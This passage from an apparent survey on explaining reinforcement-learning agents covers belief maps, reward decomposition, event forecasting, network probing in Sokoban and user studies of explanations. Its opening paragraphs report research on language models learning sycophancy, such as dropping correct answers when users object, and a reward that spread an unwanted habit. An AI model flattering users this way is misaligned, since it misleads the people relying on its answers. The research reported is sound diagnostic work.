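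Scoring individual responses gave unstable results. After Nautiyal controlled for each response's fluency, the scores identified responses with the habit better than chance in two of three runs. When he generated new responses from the model in one of those two runs, the result was no longer clearly better than chance. Gradients for the planted word gave a more consistent signal, but a habit like flattery isn't tied to a single word.

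Rachum and colleagues suggest measuring sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by the probability that a model replies "You're right to push back". They haven't tested this, and a model could flatter people with different phrases and still score zero. Other researchers have studied which stage of training the habit comes from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained as assistants, but appeared in every version tested after that training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that example responses written for models to imitate are, on average, about as sycophantic as the data recording which responses people prefer. Neither study identifies the examples that taught a model to flatter.

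OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a training reward without scoring individual records. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. The researchers then compared responses with and without creature words for the same training tasks. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the responses with creature words.

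The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's responses became training examples for later models, which then mentioned goblins more often. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out the creature words, but did not report retraining a model with only the reward changed, so the evidence for the cause is strong but indirect.

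## When to expect an outcome

Suppose the chance of a collision in the delivery robot's corridor is 8 per cent. Both routes then have a Q-value of 12, but they differ in when and whether the parcel arrives. A parcel sent through the corridor arrives at step 4 with probability 0.92, and otherwise doesn't arrive at all because the robot has hit someone. A parcel sent through the hall always arrives at step 8.

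A Q-value is an average of total rewards, so very different futures can have the same Q-value. The Q-value alone is therefore not enough to predict what will happen or when.

### Why Q-values are not enough

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that one cannot in general work out an agent's intended outcome from its Q-values after training. In the example used for the proof, an agent first goes up or down, with no reward for either, and then chooses between an action with a reward of 2 and one with a reward of 1. It can finish with 2 whichever way it goes first, so the starting state has a value of 2, which doesn't reveal which way the agent will go. According to their theorem, the problem arises in any MDP with more than one optimal policy. The robot's building is such an MDP when the collision chance is exactly 8 per cent.

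Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method can supply this kind of explanation, but their proof covers only methods that rely on the values. Someone who also has the agent's policy, including its rule for breaking ties, can run it in a simulator and record what happens. Kim and colleagues chose simulation for TalkToAgent's forecasts because it works without retraining the agent. However, many real tasks have no simulator. A simulation also shows what happens when the agent acts, which may differ from what the agent expects according to its learned estimates.

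### Belief maps

To capture those expectations, Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a second table during training. For each state and action, this belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ lists how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action from then on. The update copies Q-learning, with a count of visits in place of the reward:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right)$$

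Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$.

For the crowded corridor, where the collision chance is 0.3, the robot's map would contain four steps, 0.7 deliveries and 0.3 collisions. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives back the Q-value:

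$$4 \times (-1) + 0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times (-30) = 1$$

Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values always match in this way if both tables start at zero, because each update changes both in the same proportion. The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. In blackjack, where the reward depends on the dealer's cards, the researchers met this condition by adding separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because they start with random weights, but a network can still learn an approximate map.

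The map matches the agent's Q-values even when they are wrong, so it is useful for finding mistakes. One blackjack agent learned from a small, fixed set of stored games and tended to stop drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust. A simulation would have shown the early stopping but not the overestimate behind it.

In cart-pole, the map and the simulation differed for another reason. The simulated cart follows the same course every time, but the agent receives only rough categories for position, speed and angle. Many courses fit what the agent observes, so its map spreads over many states.

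The researchers also compared maps for an agent's best and second-best actions in Taxi, a grid game in which a car picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state, the maps showed two equally good routes, which is the ambiguity the theorem describes. In another, they showed that the second-best action would leave the car stuck where it was.

Yau and colleagues acknowledge that belief maps are practical only for small problems. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so a full set of maps has 9 million entries. They suggest recording concepts instead of states, so that a chess program's map could predict a pinned knight without listing every possible board.

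The maps also don't show when something will happen. Without discounting, an entry gives only the expected number of visits. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state the agent is certain to reach in four steps and a state it has a 66 per cent chance of being in now both have an entry of about 0.66.

### Rewards one step at a time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which replaces the single Q-value with a list of $N+1$ numbers. The first $N$ are the expected rewards for each of the next $N$ steps, and the last is the expected total for all later steps. The numbers add up to the Q-value, which the agent still uses to choose actions.

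The table shows the robot's expected reward at each step when the corridor is crowded, without discounting.

| Route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1 | −1 | −1 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +19 | 12 |

The table shows when each run will end, but the +4 is still an average. At step 4 the robot either delivers the parcel, for a reward of +19 including the cost of the step, or hits someone, for −31. Also splitting the reward into its components would separate these two outcomes.

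To learn the list, the agent compares each number with a target based on the next state $s'$ and the best action there, $a^*$:

$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a^*) \ \text{ for } 1 \le i < N, \qquad y_N = \gamma\left[q_{N-1}(s',a^*) + q_N(s',a^*)\right]$$

The reward just received is the target for the first number. The other targets come from the next state's list, shifted by one place, because a reward three steps from the next state is four steps from the present one. The last two numbers in that list are combined. Training adjusts each number separately. When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the total, it did not learn the right list, which makes sense because many lists have the same total.

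For long tasks, each number can cover several steps. If each covers five, thirty steps need six numbers, but the timing is less precise.

Towers and colleagues trained new Atari agents to imitate existing ones and learn the lists at the same time. The table shows average scores for lists covering 25 steps.

| Game | Original agent | Agent with TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
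| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The method does not seem to harm performance. The new agents scored higher, but this is not evidence that the method helps, because they had up to four million extra training steps. Training was about 10 per cent slower, partly because the new agent had to query the original. The lists describe the new agent, so using them to explain the original requires assuming that the two act alike.

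In Space Invaders, the predicted rewards came every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often the player can shoot an alien. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks at particular steps, while later ones were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predicted reward came slightly sooner if the agent fired than if it did nothing, and the predictions after that were almost the same. The agent would probably fire soon in either case, so the choice affected only when the first reward came.

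A saliency map can also show which parts of the screen affect a particular future reward. In one Breakout scene, the ball mattered most for the next reward and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead.

### The chance of an event at each step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts events instead of rewards. The user names an event, such as a collision, and the method estimates its probability at each future step. For the crowded corridor, it would give a 0.7 probability of delivery and a 0.3 probability of collision, both at step 4. For the hall, it would give a probability of 1 for delivery at step 8.

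Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) first learns $Q_h(s,a)$, the expected number of times the event will happen in the next $h$ steps, with later occurrences counted for less if $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $e$ be 1 if the event happens at the current step and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow Q_h(s,a) + \alpha\left[e + \gamma\, Q_{h-1}(s',a') - Q_h(s,a)\right], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

where $a'$ is an action drawn from the agent's policy in the next state. The probability of the event at step $h$ is then the difference between neighbouring totals:

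$$P_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_h(s,a) - Q_{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^{h-1}}$$

For deliveries through the crowded corridor, $Q_3$ is 0 and $Q_4$ is 0.7, so the probability at step 4 is 0.7.

TPD can learn its estimates from data in which another policy chose the actions, such as one that explores more. It can therefore predict what would follow an action that the agent rarely takes, which is needed to answer "why not" questions. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates become exact in the long run if the method uses tables, the data keep covering every state and action, and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

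They trained the agent first and the predictors afterwards, so the explanations had no effect on its performance. This doesn't conflict with Yau's theorem, because the predictors learn from new experience of the environment and not just from the Q-values. The method needs this extra data and a separate set of estimates for every event and every number of steps.

The test was a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of failing because the taxi is stuck in traffic. In one situation with 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed that the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and drop the passenger off after step 20. The predictions therefore showed how much fuel the agent needs to skip the petrol station. They also showed a small chance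 of refuelling even with 10 units, because an early delay would make the taxi turn back.

To measure accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities from the rules of the game. The average squared errors were all below 0.0006, equivalent to a typical error of less than 2.5 percentage points. The largest errors were far bigger, and the table gives them in percentage points, averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment.

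| Event | Actions the agent chose | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 12.0 | 44.0 |
| Pick-up | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| Refuelling | 22.8 | 20.5 |
| Running out of fuel | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Traffic delay | 28.0 | 47.7 |
| Move | 28.0 | 77.7 |

Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable and trustworthy, which is fair for most situations. But an average can hide serious errors, because most events have almost no chance of happening at most steps and are easy to predict there. The worst errors were usually in predictions for actions the agent did not choose, which comparisons depend on.

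The errors were also mostly underestimates. Every estimate starts at zero, and estimates for long periods build on those for shorter ones, so an early low value carries over to later steps. Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating when the outcome is an accident or an empty fuel tank.

### A single chance of success

People who don't need to know when each event will happen may prefer one figure for the chance that an action leads to success. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, compare three ways to get it:

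- **Memory:** The agent records every run and divides the number of successful uses of an action in a state by the total number of uses.
- **Learning:** The agent updates an estimate $\mathbb{P}$ alongside its Q-values. The flag $\varphi$ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise: $\mathbb{P}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{P}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\varphi + \mathbb{P}(s',a') - \mathbb{P}(s,a)\right]$.
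- **Introspection:** A formula converts the Q-value directly into a percentage.

The introspection formula starts from a task whose only reward, $R^T$, comes at the end. If the agent is $n$ steps away, its Q-value is about $R^T\gamma^n$, so one can calculate $n$ from the Q-value. The researchers then rescale this distance to look like a probability:

$$\hat P = \tfrac12 \log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1$$

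They replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1, and reduce the figure further if actions sometimes fail at random.

This formula needs no extra memory or training, but it does not really calculate a probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, each extra step lowers the result by about 2.3 percentage points, so a delivery that is certain to happen in eight steps has an 82 per cent "chance of success". The formula also can't distinguish actions with equal Q-values. Applied to the delivery robot, with $R^T = 20$, it gives these results:

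| Route | Q-value | Formula (%) | True chance of delivery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, collision chance 8% | 12 | 89 | 92 |
| Hall | 12 | 89 | 100 |
| Crowded corridor | 1 | 35 | 70 |

The formula assumes that the only reward comes at the end. The robot's penalties for each step and for collisions violate this assumption, as do many real tasks.

Cruz and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated robot that crosses a floor of six rooms to reach a table. They used the memory method as the standard and found mean squared errors below 0.01 for the formula and between 0.011 and 0.018 for the learned estimates. In one case, the learned estimate was slightly further from the standard than a copy of the standard with noise deliberately added.

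This is weak evidence against the learned estimates, because the standard counts every run since the start of training. Those runs include early failures that the trained robot would no longer repeat, so the standard can understate the robot's current chance of success. The learned estimates give more weight to recent experience. They are also the only ones of the three that aim directly at the current policy's chance of success, and for the robot's crowded corridor they would approach 0.7.

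Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, extended the formula to a simulated drone looking for a mailbox. Some of the drone's Q-values were negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the researchers rescaled the Q-values in each state to bring the highest one observed there close to the maximum reward. One example explanation gave moving left a 97 per cent chance of success and moving right 88 per cent.

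After this rescaling, the best action looks almost certain to succeed, even if it is a bad one. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that failed to learn the task could still show high chances of success. In their second task, new mailboxes keep appearing and the drone never finishes, so it isn't clear what "success" would mean.

Such errors matter because people find these explanations useful. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, showed robots' actions to 183 people and asked them to rate the explanations' usefulness from 0 to 10. The 84 people with little knowledge of machine learning rated explanations with Q-values 1.94 on average and those with percentages 7.56. The 22 who considered themselves experts rated them 7.33 and 8.36. Some of the percentages came from the introspection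 formula, and participants could not tell whether "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table" was accurate.

### Reading a plan inside the network

The methods described so far either predict outcomes from outside the agent's network or add new outputs to it. In some agents, researchers can predict future actions directly from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a model of how the game works or a procedure for searching through possible moves. Its network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of three layers and updates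 them three times before every move.

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction of the agent's next box push off that square, or that there would be none. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did much better than similar probes that received only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

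A probe can find information that the network contains but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activations. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" at the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after these edits, and after edits that used random patterns of similar size.

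| Layer | Agent's own route (%) | Random edit (%) | Box's route (%) | Random edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the patterns guide the agent's behaviour, although the results of the random edits varied widely. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps at the start. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time the researchers could first read its plans with the probes.

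Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, examined a similar agent on much harder puzzles. Their probe for box movements was over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan for a box changed the agent's action as intended 49 per cent of the time. In 83 per cent of cases, an edit worked for at least one of the three other directions. By the same two measures, edits to the agent's own planned route worked only 7 and 21 per cent of the time, although a probe could predict that route fairly well.

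A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), shows how to read the plan without probes. It examines the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square. Many channels represent a direction, and a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others, the long-term channels, store later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first box has passed.

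The researchers then stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The channels also show that the network builds a plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps. Stronger routes then suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. The researchers used this knowledge to get the agent to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

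It is less clear whether the agent evaluates complete plans before choosing one. Bush and colleagues show cases where it drops a route that doesn't work and finds a longer one, which they take as a sign of evaluation. The 2024 study looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, but reported this negative result with low confidence. The activations therefore show which route the agent will take more clearly than why it prefers that route.

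Sokoban is also an unusually easy case. The network's internal grid lines up with the board, and every move has a predictable result, so knowing the agent's actions is enough to know the outcome. A similar plan inside the delivery robot might include taking the corridor without predicting whether someone will step out of a door.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

An agent's expectation can be easy to read and still be wrong. If the robot has never hit anyone, a belief map or a TRD list may correctly show that the robot expects no collisions, and people who relied on this would be unprepared for one.

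Calibration is a way to measure the difference. A prediction method is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. To test this, one collects many predictions, groups those with similar probabilities, and compares each group's average prediction $\bar p_b$ with the share of cases $f_b$ in which the event happened. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, a common summary is

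$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - f_b\right|$$

Suppose the robot always takes the corridor, which is crowded on one trip in five, and predicts a 5 per cent chance of collision every time. The true average is $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.1$, so the calibration error is 0.05. A robot that always predicted 10 per cent would have no calibration error, but its prediction would be far too low in a crowd and too high otherwise. Checking the crowded and empty trips separately is therefore important.

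Estimating the chance of a rare event takes a lot of data. If the true chance of a collision in the empty corridor is 5 per cent, 100 trips would typically produce between 3 and 7 collisions, and 8 would not be very surprising. But the hall would be the better route if the true chance were above 8 per cent, so 100 trips may not be enough to show which route is better. Predictions for the foil are even harder to check, because the trained robot's records contain no runs through a crowd and few people would send it through one to count collisions. A simulator can supply the missing runs if its crowds behave like real ones.

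Towers and colleagues describe the expected rewards in their Atari games as the agent's confidence, because a reward that is either 0 or 1 has an expected value equal to its probability. But they don't report how often rewards arrived when the agent predicted them with, say, 90 per cent probability. Ruggeri and colleagues' comparison with exact probabilities is a stricter test than calibration, but it requires knowing the environment's rules. For other cases, they suggest adding error margins through conformal prediction, which sets the margins based on how far off earlier predictions were.

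How to fix a wrong prediction depends on what produced it. An agent with TRD chooses its actions using the same numbers it reports, so the error behind a wrong forecast may also affect its behaviour. TPD's predictors are separate from the policy. If they underestimate the chance of running out of fuel, the taxi may still be refuelling at the right times, in which case only the explanation needs fixing.

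## Whether explanations help people understand agents

An accurate forecast or saliency map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers mainly judge explanations by measuring fidelity, testing whether people can predict the agent's behaviour or find its faults, and asking people how satisfied they are or how much they trust the agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that each measure rests on a different idea of what it means to understand an agent: having a simpler model that gives similar results, being able to predict what the agent does, or feeling that one understands it.

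### Why the measures disagree

A complete list of the parameters in the delivery robot's network would have perfect fidelity, but nobody could use it to predict where the robot will turn. The explanation "The robot picks the best route for the conditions" is true and might satisfy a visitor, but it doesn't help with that prediction either.

People can also predict an agent's actions well without understanding the agent. Like the surrogate that always takes the corridor, someone who always guesses "corridor" would be right on most trips, but would score only 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of crowded and empty corridors.

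Trust is harder to interpret because more of it isn't always better. If the robot fails to detect people in poor light, a good explanation should make an operator trust it less after dark. *ReShap* (2026), which presents a method for making policies readable, includes a "trust calibration" task in which people watch agents play and rate their trust from 1 to 5. These ratings measure calibration only when compared with each agent's performance.

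In the other part of that study, people work out the agent's next action by hand from the readable policy, which tests whether they can follow it. Kohler and colleagues estimated the effort of following a policy from computing time and program size, without involving people.

### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people's ratings of an explanation show what they think of it but not whether it helps with a particular problem. Ratings may also depend heavily on who answers and how researchers word the questions. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do.

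They propose different measures for debugging, where developers check or investigate an agent, and for teaming, where people work with one. The table applies their main measures to the delivery robot.

| Purpose | What to measure | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the next action | Will it enter the hall or the corridor? | Says little about long tasks |
| Debugging | Identifying the goal | Did it learn to deliver quickly or to avoid people? | Requires several agents with different rewards |
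| Debugging | Identifying the sub-goal | Is it going to the lift or to the charger? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Finding a change that alters the action | How many people would have to leave the corridor? | The smallest change is costly to compute |
| Teaming | Completing a task | How many parcels do the robot and a porter deliver together? | A team may do well without explanations |
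| Teaming | Conflict | How often do they block each other's way? | Difficult to measure |

They also suggest recording how long people take, although this measure is noisy.

Having people predict the agent's next action is the easiest of these tests to set up, but it is unsuitable for explanations that reveal the action. Someone who reads "the robot is turning into the hall because the corridor is crowded" can copy the right answer from it. To use the test, researchers would have to remove the action from the explanation, even if people need it. Goal descriptions cause a similar problem when people have to identify the agent's goal, as do counterfactual explanations when people have to say what would change its action.

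One solution is to ask people about new situations, as Madumal and colleagues did with their StarCraft clips. This tests whether an explanation of one decision helps them understand the next.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation, because people may guess well or have a bias towards certain answers. They suggest this group could instead see a plain description of the agent's next action. They would keep ratings as a supplement, since people may not adopt a tool they dislike. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can also show whether an explanation has left them with strong but wrong beliefs.

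### Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds of explanation, separately and together. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, the agent's tank had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent gained points when the tank damaged enemies and lost points when the tank or its friends took damage.

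At each point, participants predicted the target and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could help participants only with later predictions.

At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions for concepts such as maximising points and attacking enemies instead of friends. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither ($p = 0.005$). Across all four groups, reward bars had a significant effect ($p = 0.012$), but saliency maps did not ($p = 0.086$).

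The predictions were less encouraging. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions, and the best explanation depended on the situation.

| Decision points | Result |
|---|---|
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst, and people with neither did best |
| 3, 4 and 7, with an enemy tank | The two groups with reward bars did best |
| 10 and 12, with similar enemies | No group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing |
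| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75 per cent of people without explanations were right |

At point 6, one person who saw no explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another person, who saw both explanations, tried to combine the tank's own health, whether each object was a friend, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

Using both explanations together also took a lot of effort. People who saw reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Those who saw both felt more pressed for time than the sum of the two explanations' separate effects would predict. In a shorter account of the experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) report that this group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10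 for the other three groups combined. Part of the burden came from the experiment's design, which gave people with both explanations four rows of saliency maps and those with saliency maps alone only one.

The agent also had an unplanned flaw. While learning, it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and its estimates still included the resulting penalties after it had stopped. Eight people described this "paranoia". All of them had seen reward bars, so the bars seem to have made the flaw visible, but only about one in eight of the people who saw them mentioned it.

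Anderson and colleagues also found that people who saw only reward bars referred to the state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. Many of them predicted the agent's action by imagining what its next reward bars would look like. An explanation can draw attention away from the game, which sometimes contains all the information people need.

### Which scenes to show and what to highlight

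Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps add anything to a video summary. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for the normal score, one only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

The 133 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each saw one of four kinds of video summary. The clips showed either typical scenes, picked at random from the agent's games, or important and varied scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half the participants also saw saliency maps as green highlighting on the video. All participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf.

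The table shows average results. The score for objects is a total for the three agents, with points taken off for wrong choices. Guessing would pick the better agent half the time. The satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 5, are for the task of analysing the agents' strategies.

| Summary | Score for objects | Better agent chosen (%) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical scenes | 1.50 | 54 | 3.17 |
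| Typical scenes with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65 | 3.12 |
| Important scenes | 2.50 | 70 | 3.63 |
| Important scenes with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71 | 3.52 |

Showing people important scenes instead of typical ones significantly improved the score for objects, with or without saliency maps. It also significantly helped them choose the better agent when there were no maps. Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement on any measure. With typical scenes, the score for objects was half as high with maps as without them, but the study did not test whether the maps did harm.

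The maps may have been accurate but unhelpful for this task. Huber and colleagues found that the agents focused mostly on the area around Pacman, not directly on goals such as power pills. People who saw important scenes with maps described the strategy somewhat better in words, mainly because they noticed this focus, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.088$).

Many people seem to have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people misread the highlighting and thought an agent was good because its attention covered many areas, when it had not yet learned what was important.

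Experience with AI may help people use saliency maps. Seventeen participants in the task of choosing the better agent had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, those who saw important scenes with saliency maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the scenes alone. But these groups had only four and five people, so it would take a larger study to show whether the difference is real.

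In an earlier Pacman experiment, described in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match saliency maps to the right scenes, which shows only that they could recognise the objects in the maps. According to Huber and colleagues, the maps gave no clear advantage when people predicted the agent's next action.

### Identifying an agent's goal

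Most agents learn to collect reward over many steps, so people may need to know an agent's goal more than its next move. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four separate goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible.

One hundred people recruited through the website Prolific answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, choosing the agent's goal from the list and rating their confidence. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The last three columns are average ratings from 1 to 5.

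| Method | What people saw | Correct goal (%) | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| TRD summary | Text and chart of expected rewards over 40 steps | 34.9 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Action description | Sentence giving the next action | 28.7 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | Saliency map | 22.5 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

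Only with the training videos did people do clearly better than guessing on every goal. With the TRD summaries, they did well on one goal, losing a life, where 50.5 per cent of answers were correct. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. On the other three goals, they averaged only about 30 per cent.

People's ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped. They said they understood the action descriptions almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the descriptions. The TRD summaries had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings. Within each method, ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy.

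People's confidence predicted their accuracy only with the videos, where they were right 31 per cent of the time when unconfident and 60 per cent when very confident. With action descriptions, people felt confident or very confident about more than half of their answers, but only about 28 per cent of those answers were correct, and very confident answers were correct 21 per cent of the time. Someone debugging a real agent could easily act on a wrong answer they felt confident about.

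The comparison isn't equally fair to all four methods. SARFA and the action descriptions explain a single move, and several goals can lead to the same move. Ms. Pac-Man might turn left to eat a dot or to escape a ghost. The low scores therefore show that these methods don't reveal an agent's goal, but the methods may still explain its next action. An action description would score close to 100 per cent if people were asked to predict that action, which illustrates Gyevnar and Towers' objection.

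The study had no group without explanations, so it did not measure what people would have guessed anyway. People chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 action descriptions, although it was the right answer for only 100. They identified that goal correctly 46.5 per cent of the time, but part of this success may come from assuming that any agent wants to stay alive. The action descriptions are a rough substitute for the missing group, since they contain little more than the agent's move, and people did much better with the videos. However, the videos show the agent pursuing its goal, so an ordinary recording of its play might have worked just as well.

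Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing. The survey also had no attention checks after the introduction, and the agents sometimes performed poorly at their own goals. Clearer instructions might improve the scores but would not make the ratings already collected more reliable.

### Explanations while working together

Explanations can fail to help even when they are accurate and easy to read. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied 38 people who played the cooking game Overcooked with an agent. One part of the agent's policy picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another carries it out. The explanations reported the chosen subtask, so they described a real step in the agent's decision.

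People received these messages as text, as speech or not at all, over four sessions. The messages had no significant effect on performance. Those who heard speech felt a significantly weaker bond with the agent, while text had no such effect. The researchers suggest that speech made people expect a partner that could plan with them, but the agent only reacts to the current situation and may change its subtask at the next step.

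With 38 people in three groups, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. An earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, which Fernandes and Sardinha summarise, found that the effect depended on experience. Short status messages helped beginners, while experts did worse with explanations. Participants gave higher ratings to agents that explained themselves, regardless of the effect on performance.

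### What a fair test would need

To compare two explanation methods fairly, researchers should use the same agent and a question that both methods are meant to answer. For example, they could compare reward bars with simulated outcomes as explanations of why the robot avoided the corridor. A saliency map answers a different question, so it would not belong in that comparison.

The test also needs a group that sees the same recordings for the same length of time but gets no explanation, so that any difference comes from the explanation and not from extra practice. In the experiment on the coffee-making robot, another group shown ordinary photographs of the kitchen would have been useful.

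Some of the agents in a study should have faults that the researchers already know about, because researchers rarely know the true reasons behind a neural network's decisions. If they build a robot that can't detect people in poor light, they know the right diagnosis. They should also include agents without faults, or people could score well by reporting a fault every time.

Finally, the participants should resemble the people who would use the explanation, because a building manager and a machine learning engineer have different knowledge and would use it differently.

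The table shows how far four comparisons meet these conditions. The last is Amitai and colleagues' driving experiment, which compared ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

| Experiment | Same agents for all methods | Group without explanations | Known faults | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | Yes | Yes | One, unplanned | 124 people without AI training |
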